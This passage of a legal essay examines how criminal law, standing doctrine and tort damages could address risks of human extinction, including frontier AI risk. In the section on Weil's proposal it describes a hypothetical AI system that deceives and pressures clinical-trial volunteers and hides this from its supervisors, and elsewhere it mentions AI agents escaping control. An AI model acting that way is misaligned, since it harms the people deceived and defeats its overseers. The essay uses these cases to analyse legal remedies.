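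McKinnon's definition of recklessness makes a conviction even harder, because it requires people to be conscious that the danger they impose is impermissible. The president in her example believes that climate change is a hoax, so he is not conscious of any danger. An executive who sincerely thinks that the benefits justify the risk does not consider it impermissible. A better definition would require awareness of the risk and let the court decide whether it was justified. Many legal systems also treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it, which might apply to the president if he suspected that the scientists were right.

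Legislators could also drop the mental element. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) presents an argument for strict liability, under which developers would be guilty if their AI agents escaped control and endangered society, just as chemical manufacturers can be guilty of letting their products into rivers. It also presents the counter-argument that researchers are already trying to make these systems safe. Strict liability is acceptable for fines on companies, but for a crime with the name and penalties of postericide, it would punish people who had taken every precaution anyone could think of.

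The fairest test may be how the developer dealt with disagreement between risk estimates. A court can find out whether the developer commissioned independent assessments, told the authorities about the pessimistic ones and waited for an answer. A developer who hides two pessimistic estimates from the regulator is reckless even if five optimistic ones turn out to be right.

### Driving the danger underground

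McKinnon concedes that a law against postericide might increase the danger, because the people it threatens would mostly be rich and powerful and might go to great lengths to hide what they were doing. She accepts that this could be a reason to leave the law as it is.

The problem is most serious for near misses, because the developer may be the only one who knows that one occurred. Reporting it would amount to a confession, but if the developer stays silent, engineers elsewhere will learn nothing from the mistake and might repeat it. Aviation authorities have faced a smaller version of this problem. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an inadvertent breach of the rules to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty if no crime or accident was involved. A postericide law could similarly protect people who report a danger at once and help to remove it, while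 punishing concealment severely. This would give every worried employee a reason to report before anyone else does, though it would not sway a company that expects never to be caught.

### Omnicide as a separate crime

The 2021 paper argues that omnicide is not a special case of genocide or of crimes against humanity, which is correct under existing law. It also argues that a convention is urgent because technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses are developing fast and could enable many governments and private actors to each cause extinction on their own. It does not offer a complete theory of the crime.

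The philosopher Torres has written since 2018 about "omnicidal agents", people who want to destroy humanity. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes several possible motives: to punish the world for past genocides or environmental damage, to end human suffering, to let AI start afresh without human flaws, or to feel the power of killing everyone. A crime of omnicide would fill two gaps in existing law. A charge of genocide would be doubtful because none of these people singles out a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and the Rome Statute would offer no charge of crimes against humanity if one of them acted alone.

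The price of requiring intent is that the crime covers very little else:

| Test case | Postericide | Omnicide |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Covered, if the conduct only has to be fit to create an extinction mechanism | Not covered, because the developer hoped nobody would die |
| Untraceable deaths | Not covered, because a million deaths over decades do not threaten the species | Not covered |
| Delayed harm | Covered, if the offender intended it or knew the danger | Covered only as an attempt, and only if the offender intended it |
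| Loss of self-government | Not covered, though McKinnon thinks a tyrannical world government could damage security on a similar scale | Not covered |

A convention could add a lesser offence for recklessness, much as national law has manslaughter alongside murder. The result would be similar to postericide.

Nuclear weapons would be a problem for either proposal. McKinnon lists nuclear winter among the catastrophes that concern her. A government that threatens massive retaliation does not want a war, but it intends to launch its missiles if attacked, and it is unclear whether the officers who keep those missiles ready would be committing a crime. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. The nuclear powers would insist on an exception for deterrence, and many other states would ask why the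 treaty left out the best-known means of destroying humanity.

### A crime that leaves no court

If someone commits omnicide, no police, judges or prisons will remain. Critics can therefore object that the law would threaten a punishment nobody could impose. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges that responsibility may seem moot if an AI system ends humanity, but distinguishes that case from attacks that fall short of it.

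The usual reply to the objection that no court would survive human extinction is that courts would try people for attempting or preparing the crime. Treason is similar, because plotters who seize the state rarely stand trial and prosecutors deal with those who fail. The Rome Statute already punishes attempts at its crimes once the offender takes a substantial step. That may be too late to prevent extinction, because if the substantial step is releasing a virus, the police need to arrest the offender while the virus is still in storage.

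An omnicide convention could borrow offences of planning and preparation from other laws. The Genocide Convention punishes conspiracy, so members of a group can be guilty as soon as they agree on a plan. For a lone offender, Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 is a better model, since it makes any preparation for a terrorist act a crime if the person intends to carry it out. These offences depend heavily on proof of intent, because a preparatory step such as buying laboratory equipment is innocent in itself. They must also not criminalise the expression of opinions, such as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement's view that humanity should die out through people's free choices.

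Much of the preparation for destroying humanity is already illegal. States that belong to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention must prohibit developing or possessing such weapons, and in 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A person who cultures a deadly virus to kill everyone is therefore breaking the law in many countries. A crime of omnicide would allow an international trial where a national one fails, and it would cover methods that are not weapons in the ordinary sense.

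Deterrence is a weaker argument for criminalising omnicide than for criminalising postericide. Someone who plans to die with everyone else has no reason to fear prison afterwards, although the prospect of arrest beforehand may deter accomplices and suppliers. A law against postericide would mostly target people who expect to go on living and so have reason to fear punishment.

For such people, the timing of the penalty is crucial. The developer in the near miss can expect to keep the profits in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. In the remaining case, everybody is dead, including anyone who might have punished the developer. A penalty that depends on the catastrophe therefore has no deterrent effect, however severe it is. Only a penalty for taking the risk can deter the developer. McKinnon's proposed crime provides one because it is complete as soon as the danger arises, when there are normally still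 courts to impose the penalty.

Punishment has purposes besides deterrence. McKinnon draws on the view that international trials express humanity's condemnation of what the defendant did. Like deterrence, this purpose does not require extinction to have happened, but it does require an audience that believes the danger was real. A jury can imagine a drunk driver hitting a child at a crossing, but it would be much harder to convince the world that a laboratory nearly destroyed humanity when nothing visible happened.

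### The proposals since 2021

In 2017 McKinnon announced a book on the crime, *Endangering Humanity*, which Routledge was to publish in 2018, but it does not seem to have appeared. She restated the proposal in 2019 in UNESCO's magazine, the *Courier*, with climate change as the main example. The questions she had left for the book, such as who exactly can be guilty and how severe the punishment should be, remain largely open. The omnicide paper was also meant as a foundation for later research. No government seems to have proposed either crime.

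The proposals to criminalise postericide and omnicide would each need a state to sponsor them. In JURIST's *When a State Decides It Can't Win, It Begins to Punish Civilians* (2026), the former UN chief prosecutor David Crane lists a new convention and an amendment to an existing treaty among the ways to create an international crime. Supporters of making ecocide a crime have chosen amendment, and postericide could follow the same route. The omnicide paper recommends a convention, which can be very slow to adopt. Bassiouni (2010) complained that crimes against humanity still had no specialised treaty after a century of mass killing. Courts have tried these crimes since Nuremberg, but according to Human Rights Watch, states could adopt a treaty on them in 2029 at the earliest.

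## When a private claimant may sue over a danger to everyone

If a court will order a dangerous activity to stop, people who fear a catastrophe do not have to wait for governments to agree on a new crime. Roman law allowed a similar claim on a small scale. Any citizen could sue for a fixed penalty if someone kept an object on a ledge from which it could fall into the street, even if it had never fallen. Lawyers call this an actio popularis, a claim that a member of the public brings in the general interest without having suffered a personal injury. The constitutions of Portugal and South Africa allow similar claims today, but most courts require the claimant to have a personal stake.

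English judges were stricter than the Romans about dangers that affect the public. In a 1535 case, Justice Fitzherbert gave the example of a ditch dug across a highway. It obstructs every traveller, but only the rider whose horse falls into it at night can sue. Courts in England and the United States still generally require a private claimant in public nuisance to show damage different from everyone else's. Nobody could show that in the near miss, because the developer exposed eight billion people to the same risk of death. A person can also seek an injunction against a future injury to their own body or property, but normally has to show that the injury is likely. A 1 in 10,000 chance is not likely in the ordinary sense. Most of the leading cases on shared dangers are therefore claims against governments for permitting or supporting the dangerous activity.

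### Injuries that everyone shares

Article III of the U.S. Constitution limits the federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court has derived a three-part test of standing from these words and set it out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The claimant must have an injury in fact, meaning one that is concrete, personal, and actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a favourable ruling must be likely to redress it.

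The claimants in *Lujan* wanted the government to consider endangered species when it helped pay for projects abroad. Two of their members had travelled to see the habitats of the Nile crocodile and the Asian elephant and hoped to go back, but had no definite plans. The majority held that a wish to return some day did not make any injury imminent. Congress had passed a law that let "any person" sue over breaches of the Endangered Species Act, but the majority held that this did not entitle the claimants to sue. Someone whose only complaint is that the government should obey the law has a generalised grievance, which every citizen shares, and federal courts will not hear it. Congress therefore mostly cannot create an actio popularis in the federal courts by statute, as other countries' legislatures can in their own courts.

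The bar on generalised grievances does not automatically exclude a claim about extinction, because an injury can be concrete even if everyone shares it. In 1973 the Supreme Court warned that if it turned injured people away because many others were also injured, nobody could challenge the most harmful things a government does. In 1998 it gave mass torts and interference with voting rights as examples of concrete injuries that very many people may share.

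The U.S. Supreme Court divided over this point in *Massachusetts et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency et al* (2007), after the agency had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Massachusetts was losing coastal land to the rising sea, and five justices held that the same risk to other places did not reduce its interest in the case. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that global warming is "harmful to humanity at large" and so cannot be a particular injury to anyone. The majority has the better argument, since a person who dies in a general catastrophe loses as much as one who dies alone. However, the majority also gave weight to the claimant's being a state, so a private person cannot rely on everything in the ruling.

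The loss of self-government sounds vague, but it fits these rules better than one might expect. If rulers abolished elections, each voter would lose a concrete legal right, however many others lost it too. German voters can even complain while elections are still being held. In 1993 the German Federal Constitutional Court let individual voters challenge the Maastricht Treaty on the ground that parliament was transferring so many powers to the European Union that the right to elect parliament would become empty. Critics see this kind of complaint as, in effect, an actio popularis. It would be less useful against a takeover that nobody votes on, and useless once the new rulers control the courts.

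### Half a million members and one risk

Showing that the harm is imminent is a greater obstacle for a claimant than the fact that everyone shares the danger. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court rejected their claim by five votes to four because the injury was not "certainly impending". The majority acknowledged in a footnote that the court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead. In 2021 the court confirmed that a claimant can seek an injunction over a risk of future harm if the risk is imminent and substantial, but cannot claim damages for the risk alone.

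Neither phrase specifies a number. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) comes closest to giving one. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had exempted some uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, from a general ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with nearly half a million members, argued that this would expose its members to more ultraviolet radiation. Its expert expected more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts from the additional production.

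The judges first dismissed the case in March 2006 because they found the danger too speculative, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*. They had looked at the risk per year, which was tiny. The EPA's own expert then told them that a lifetime figure was more appropriate, and in August they changed their minds. The industry put each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 200,000, while the EPA put it at 1 in 129,000. The judges inferred that two to four of NRDC's members would get cancer and held that this was enough for NRDC to sue, though it later lost the case on other grounds.

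With 500,000 members and a risk of 1 in 200,000 each, the expected number of cases is 2.5. If one member's cancer does not make another's more or less likely, the chance that no member develops cancer is (1 − 1/200,000)^500,000, or about 8 per cent, so the chance of at least one case is about 92 per cent.

The same group of people would be in far more danger in the near miss, but almost certainly none of them would come to harm:

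| | Methyl bromide | The near miss |
|---|---|---|
| What each member risks | Nonfatal skin cancer | Death |
| Chance for each member | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected cases among 500,000 members | 2.5 | 50 |
| Chance of at least one case | About 92% | 0.01% |

The last line differs so much because in the near miss the members either all die or all survive. NRDC could tell the court that at least one of its members would probably get cancer, but an association suing over the near miss would have to admit that there was a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that none of its members would die.

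The relevant line of the table depends on what counts as the injury. If the injury is the cancer or the death, a claim over the near miss fails. If it is each person's exposure to the risk, that claim is twenty times as strong as NRDC's, and the possible outcome is far worse. The judges did not choose between these views. They started from the rule that an association needs at least one member who could sue alone, which suggests that the individual risk matters. But they normally require a "substantial probability" of injury, and 1 in 200,000 is hardly that, so their conclusion seems to depend on adding up the members' risks. They also expressly left open whether numbers were the right approach.

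The same court soon became more cautious. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA*, a consumer group with 130,000 members argued that a weak safety standard for tyre-pressure warnings made its members more likely to have an accident. The D.C. Circuit (2007) asked for more evidence before deciding whether the group had standing. The group had to show that the rule substantially increased its members' risk and that their total risk was then substantial. The court dismissed the case the following year. Sturkie and Logan (2011) examine four such decisions between November 2006 and January 2008 and highlight Judge David Sentelle's repeated criticism of claims based on increased risk. Sentelle worried that courts would end up doing a legislature's work, since almost any rule slightly changes somebody's risk of something.

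The Supreme Court limited statistical standing further in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). Environmental groups had challenged rules that let the Forest Service approve small logging projects without public comment. Justice Scalia's majority opinion held that a group must name a member who will suffer the harm, unless the activity affects all its members. The majority rejected Justice Breyer's view that the groups, with several hundred thousand members, were bound to include some who would visit the affected forests.

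That exception is important for extinction. The groups in *Summers* could not say which of their members would walk in which forest, but the near miss puts everyone at risk, so an association could name any member. *Summers* therefore rules out the argument that somebody in a large group will probably be hurt, which a claimant in the near miss could not use anyway. It leaves open whether a small risk of death to a named person is an injury.

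Lower courts have not settled the question. In April 2024, according to Justia, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let three groups challenge an exemption that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had granted to a power plant, because the potential harm they alleged was not speculative. On 25 June 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California reached the opposite result in *Clean Air Council, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, et al* (2026), a case about hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical used at some oil refineries. He held that the claimants had not alleged a "credible threat" that a probabilistic harm would materialise, though he gave them a chance to amend their claim. A large release from a refinery is the nearest everyday equivalent of the near miss, since it is improbable in any given year and could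 kill many people at once. The courts' long practice of hearing claims from people who live near reactors may explain the different results better than any comparison of the odds.

### What a court can order

Even a claimant with a serious injury may ask for more than a court can give. In *Juliana v. United States*, which began in 2015, 21 young people argued that the federal government had violated their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels. The Ninth Circuit accepted in 2020 that some of them had concrete injuries, regardless of how many other people climate change had injured. One had left her home because of water shortages, and floods had repeatedly forced another to leave his. But two of the three judges held that no court could design and supervise a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. Judge Josephine Staton dissented, comparing the government's position to shutting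 down the country's only defences while an asteroid was on its way.

The young people revised their claim, but the appeals court ordered its dismissal again in 2024. The ABA Journal's *Climate change case that 'ignited a movement' ends* reports that in March 2025 the Supreme Court refused to revive it. A later group of young people challenged President Trump's orders to increase fossil fuel production. Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026) reported in June that the Ninth Circuit had rejected their claim too. The court found that their injuries were too speculative to trace to the orders and that it had no power to grant the relief they wanted.

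The near miss would be much easier to remedy, because a judge would only have to order one developer to stop one activity. If ten developers each ran a 1-in-100,000 risk, an order against one would remove only a tenth of the danger. *Massachusetts v. EPA* suggests that a partial reduction can be enough to allow a suit, since rules on American cars would only have slowed global warming. The danger is harder to remedy if the other nine developers are abroad, particularly if one of them will take over the work.

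### The end of the world in court

The closest precedents for the near miss are the lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border that belongs to CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the litigation, calls the American suit "the world's most extreme application for a preliminary injunction", a temporary court order made before trial. It also points out that the most relevant evidence would be at the centre of a black hole.

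Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in March 2008. They feared that the collisions could turn the Earth into a lump of exotic matter called a strangelet, create a small black hole that would swallow the planet, or form a magnetic monopole that would set off another runaway reaction. They had no statute against destroying the planet to rely on, so they argued that the American government should have prepared an environmental impact statement, which the law requires only for "major Federal actions".

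Chief Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008) because she concluded that the collider was not a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 per cent, and helped to build 38 of roughly 1,890 magnets. It had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council. Gillmor did not consider whether the two men had standing or whether they were right about the physics.

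Wagner appealed, and the Ninth Circuit did address standing in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), a three-page decision that set no precedent. The judges required a "credible threat of harm" and found that he had alleged, at most, that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". His claim also failed on the other two parts of the test. An order against the American government would have changed nothing, because the machine was controlled by CERN, which Wagner had never properly served with the lawsuit. Nor was "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth" attributable to the missing statement. The judges did not object that the harm would also fall on everyone else.

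A woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, feared that in the worst case its collider would destroy the planet in less than five years. She asked the German courts to make the government act, since Germany, as one of CERN's twenty member states, could press for a limit on the collider's energy until the danger was disproved. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear her complaint, but its reasons are the most careful judicial treatment of an extinction risk among these cases.

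The court started from the state's constitutional duty to protect life. It held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Harm on an "apocalyptic" scale must be practically excluded, judged by current science and technology. If there is a comprehensible possibility of such harm that scientists are discussing or cannot entirely rule out, the state must take precautions, and must abstain if it is taking part in the activity itself. Any danger too remote to raise reasonable doubt of this kind is residual risk, which everyone in a technological society has to put up with.

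The claimant had to show that a danger existed, and she lost because she did not. She had to engage with the evidence against her theory, argue with sufficient expertise and avoid assumptions that contradicted established knowledge. General distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. Some of her mechanisms, including one she called an "atto-quasar", were unpublished and not worked out even in outline. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) gives the main finding in English, that she could not offer a "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. The judges added that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from having to give one. If it did, anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a sufficiently terrible outcome.

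That answer is convincing, because claiming that an experiment will destroy a thousand planets rather than one does not strengthen the evidence that it is dangerous. But the requirement also favours whoever runs the experiment. The American government's main evidence of safety was a report by CERN's own safety assessment group. The German judges left the scientific assessment to the government and would review only whether it had done it responsibly. An outsider who suspects a mistake may therefore need help from experts who work in the same field, and sometimes for the same institution.

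The near miss would be a much stronger case than the collider. Most physicists denied that the collider posed any danger, while the developer accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, which is far from "practically excluded". A German claimant who obtained the developer's own risk assessment could probably show a coherent danger and ask the state to intervene, though the government would keep a wide choice of measures. In an American court, the same document would help to prove a credible threat, but the judge might still consider 1 in 10,000 too small. Both claimants would need to know about the danger beforehand. At least the German court did not make the woman in the collider case wait for a final judgment in the ordinary courts, because the collider would have reached the energy she feared before then, and nobody could restore her rights if the danger proved real.

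### Victims and associations in Strasbourg

Under Article 34 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a person, group of individuals or non-governmental organisation can bring a complaint against a state to the European Court of Human Rights only if they are "claiming to be the victim" of a violation. ESCR-Net's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* explains that neither this court nor the Swiss courts generally accept an actio popularis, a claim brought in the public interest by someone who is not personally affected.

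The leading case on shared dangers is the European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women and four individual members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. They argued that their case was not an actio popularis (a claim on behalf of the general public), because heatwaves kill older women more often than other people. Although cuts in emissions can never benefit one group alone, they argued that the association was pursuing its members' interests, even if these coincided with everybody else's.

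The court found that none of the four women qualified as a victim of climate change, although they were old and some had heart or lung disease. To qualify, an individual must be intensely exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for protection because measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate. The court allowed the association to sue without showing that any of its members would qualify as a victim. The association had to be lawfully established, have the purpose of defending its members or other affected people against climate threats, and be genuinely qualified to represent them. The court then held that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

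This result is odd because an association, which cannot itself suffer from heat, could complain about it while its members could not. Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, explains it as an attempt to protect people's rights without allowing an actio popularis. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* welcomes the opening for associations but argues that the judgment effectively excludes individuals. The court followed the same pattern in October 2025 in a case about Norwegian oil exploration. It heard two associations, turned away the individual applicants and found no violation.

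If the near miss came before the Strasbourg court, the individual test would be hard to apply, since nobody is more exposed than anybody else. An association might do better, but the court has so far opened this route only for climate change. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), it refused to extend the route to associations complaining about decades of illegal dumping and burning of toxic waste near Naples. It did hear complaints from individual residents of the polluted area, and held that Italy had violated their right to life. They did not have to prove that the waste had caused any particular illness, because the risk was serious and well established. That ruling would help people in the untraceable deaths case if the state had known of the release and done nothing. It would not help them win damages from the company, since the court hears claims only against states.

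### Speaking for people not yet born

Courts can protect the future by recognising a threat to the claimant's own future or by letting living people sue on behalf of later generations. The German Federal Constitutional Court took the first approach in its *Neubauer* ruling of 24 March 2021. Young people had challenged a climate law that set emissions targets only up to 2030. The court reasoned that if Germany used up most of its remaining emissions budget by then, the claimants would face drastic restrictions on almost everything they did afterwards. It held that the law therefore already affected their freedom and that the legislature had to plan for the years after 2030.

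The German judges briefly rejected the objection that everyone was in the same position, because a person's own rights can be violated even if a very large number of other people's are too. They turned away two environmental associations because the constitution did not let associations act as advocates for nature. The individuals therefore succeeded and the associations failed, the reverse of what happened in Strasbourg three years later, so it would be wise to bring a claim over a danger to everyone in the names of both individuals and an association.

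*Neubauer* does not cover a harm delayed by 200 years, because a child who is ten today will not be alive then. The judges recognised that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but held that people who do not exist yet have no individual rights for anyone to enforce.

The Supreme Court of the Philippines went further in *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993). A group of children, acting through their parents, sued to have the country's timber licences cancelled. They alleged that the licences covered 3.89 million hectares, while only about 850,000 hectares of virgin rainforest remained. The court held that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for generations not yet born, because each generation has a responsibility to leave nature in good order for the next.

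That holding may have added little. The children were alive and had their own constitutional right to a healthy environment, so they could have sued for themselves alone. The court also decided only that the case could go ahead, and the claimants did not pursue it to a judgment cancelling the licences. In a later case, Justice Marvic Leonen of the same court objected that people who sue for the unborn may bind them to a result they had no part in choosing. This is a real problem if the representatives argue badly and lose, but it has less force against a claim to prevent extinction, because if the claim failed and extinction followed, no later generation would exist to be bound.

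## Compensation and punitive damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

A claimant who sues for negligence has to prove damage and causation as well as standing. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court restated the ordinary rule that claimants must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that they would not have suffered the damage but for the defendant's wrong. A judge therefore awards full compensation if 51 per cent sure of this, but nothing if 49 per cent sure. Lord Phillips, the court's president, accepted that some defendants therefore pay for damage they did not cause, while others do not pay for damage they did cause.

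### Loosening the proof of causation

When doctors cannot explain how a particular person fell ill, judges sometimes rely on statistics about groups. One test treats a factor as the cause if it more than doubled the person's existing risk. In the case of the untraceable deaths, 19 million people would have died of the cancer anyway and the release killed a million more, so it raised the risk by only about 5 per cent and all 20 million families would lose. If the release had killed 20 million people on top of the same 19 million, the chance that it caused any given death would be 51 per cent. All 39 million families could then win full compensation, and the company would pay for 19 million deaths it did not cause.

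Courts have mostly relaxed the rule when it would have let an obvious wrongdoer escape liability. Judith Sindell developed a tumour after her mother had taken DES, the pregnancy drug in the *Enright* case, but she could not tell which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let her recover from each company she sued according to its share of the market, unless the company proved that it had not made the pills. Market-share liability helps a claimant who knows what injured her but not who made it. It would not help the families in the untraceable deaths, because they know which company released the substance but not whether it killed any of their relatives.

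The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, faced Sindell's problem in cases of mesothelioma, a fatal cancer almost always caused by asbestos. The claimants in *Fairchild* (2002) had breathed asbestos dust while working for several employers and could not show whose dust had made them ill. According to *Fairchild reasoning published* in Liability Risk and Insurance, the judges held that claimants could recover full damages from any employer whose breach had materially increased the risk. In 2006 the judges cut each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma the same year.

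This exception can apply even when a defendant's contribution is very small. Enid Costello's employer added only 18 per cent to the asbestos she would have breathed from the general environment. If the risk rises in proportion to the amount of asbestos inhaled, the chance that her employer caused the cancer was about 15 per cent (18 out of 118). The UK Supreme Court still held the employer liable in full.

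A 15 per cent chance is not far from the 5 per cent in the untraceable deaths, but the judges have other reasons for keeping the exception narrow. In the House of Lords' *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), Lord Hoffmann noted that each judge in *Fairchild* had described the exception's limits slightly differently, and concluded that it applies only if the other possible causes work in the same way as the defendant's. A common cancer would not qualify, because it can come from smoking, radiation or heredity. The claimant must also have the disease already, which rules out claims for a near miss.

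A different solution is to pay for the chance that the claimant lost. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor in Massachusetts had failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer in time. The jury valued the death at $875,000 and found that the patient originally had a 37.5 per cent chance of surviving, so his family received that share, $328,125, for the lost chance. The House of Lords narrowly rejected this approach in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a late diagnosis had cut a man's chance of a cure from 42 to 25 per cent.

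A proportional rule for the untraceable deaths would give each of the 20 million families 5 per cent of the value of a death. The company would pay for a million deaths in total, though 19 million families would receive money for a death the company had not caused. Judge Jack Weinstein discussed a similar scheme in 1984, when he approved a $180 million settlement for American veterans exposed to the herbicide Agent Orange. Because the case settled, no court had to impose the scheme. Proportional payment seems the best available answer for mass exposure, because the company pays the right total without a court having to identify the victims.

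### Exposure without illness

Some American states let people who are not ill recover the cost of medical checks after a toxic exposure. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), New Jersey's highest court upheld an award covering regular check-ups for residents whose wells a town landfill had contaminated, but refused them damages for the increased risk of illness. Paying for check-ups would help in the case of the untraceable deaths, since doctors might catch some cancers early, but after the near miss there is nothing to check for.

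English judges drew a similar line in *Rothwell* (2007). The claimants had breathed asbestos at work because of their employers' negligence and had developed pleural plaques, which are scars on the lining of the lungs. The plaques almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into other diseases, but they show that asbestos has entered the body, and people who learn they have them often worry about future illness. According to Litigation Letter's *Pleural plaques*, the House of Lords unanimously held that neither the plaques, nor the risk of future illness, nor the anxiety was damage. The judges also rejected the claimants' argument, which the New Law Journal calls the "aggregation theory", that the three together amounted to an injury.

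A bodily change without symptoms can still count as an injury if it limits what a person can do. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court allowed a claim by factory workers whose bodies had become sensitive to platinum salts. They felt well but could no longer do jobs that would expose them to the salts. A legislature can also overrule the judges, as the Scottish Parliament did in 2009 when it made pleural plaques a ground for damages.

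The people in the near miss have an even weaker case than the claimants in *Rothwell*, because nothing in their bodies has changed and most of them never knew of the danger. Suppose a legislature nevertheless made exposure to a risk a kind of damage, as Adar and Perry propose. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so each person's damages for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would be $1,000. Few people would sue over $1,000, but if all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people did, the developer would owe $8.2 trillion.

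### Why damages do not deter extinction

Damages are supposed to deter harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. But an extinction would leave no claimant, court or company, so the prospect of damages cannot deter a company from causing one.

Damages stop adding deterrence once they exceed what a company can pay, which happens long before extinction. In AXRP's *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk* (2024), a podcast interview, the American law professor Gabriel Weil estimates that insurance coverage tends to max out at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, that covers 1,000 deaths. An uninsured company with $100 billion in assets would lose everything if it killed 10,000 people, and would lose no more if it killed a billion.

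American wrongful death law makes this worse. Weil explains that in almost every state, the estate can claim for medical bills and suffering before the death, and close relatives can claim for their own losses, but nobody can claim for the value of the life to the person who died. After a quick and painless extinction there would be no bills, no suffering and no bereaved relatives, so the damages would be zero. Weil doubts that a judge would follow this reasoning to its conclusion, but he still wants legislatures to change the rule.

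Some proposals would make more money available for compensation. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests that when an AI company cannot pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the rest of the industry should cover the remainder. That would help with a disaster the size of Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and it would give companies a reason to watch one another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers liable without proof of fault, but only after a catastrophe, such as one that kills a hundred people. Neither proposal would make anyone pay for human extinction, or for a risk of extinction that did not materialise.

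### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting damages for a catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the injured people would receive compensation for their losses, plus punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe that the developer had risked.

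His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous new drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes some of them very ill, and they sue. The system has plainly pursued a goal its developer did not intend. The harm happened to be limited to some patients, but when the developer released the system, nobody could have been confident that it would be.

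The patients might lose an ordinary negligence case, because they would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injuries. If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, there may be no precaution to name, and courts do not usually count not building the system as one. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil therefore argues for strict liability. He compares AI developers with people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger, who must pay for the injuries they cause however careful they were. He thinks courts could extend this rule to advanced AI without a radical change in the law.

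Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance, with the required amount rising with the system's dangerous abilities. A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary would then have to persuade an insurer, who loses money by being wrong. A developer who could neither get insurance nor raise enough capital to do without it could not release the system. Weil was still presenting the three parts together in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

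### The formula and an example

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that one claimant would receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm, at the time of the developer's decision, from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for.
- CP is the claimant's own compensation.
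- CT is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for.
- EP measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the one halves the other, EP is 1. If it cuts the risk of catastrophe by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure over all the harms in CT.

Suppose the developer in the near miss had run the clinical trial and injured 100 patients, each of whom lost $100,000. A 1-in-10,000 risk to 8.2 billion people is 820,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, N is $8.2 trillion. If these are the only injuries, EP and EA are equal and each patient accounts for a hundredth of CT. Each would therefore receive $82 billion in punitive damages, which is 820,000 times the compensation. The sum moves in step with the probability:

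| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Total punitive damages (N) | For each of 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | $82 trillion | $820 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | $8.2 trillion | $82 billion |
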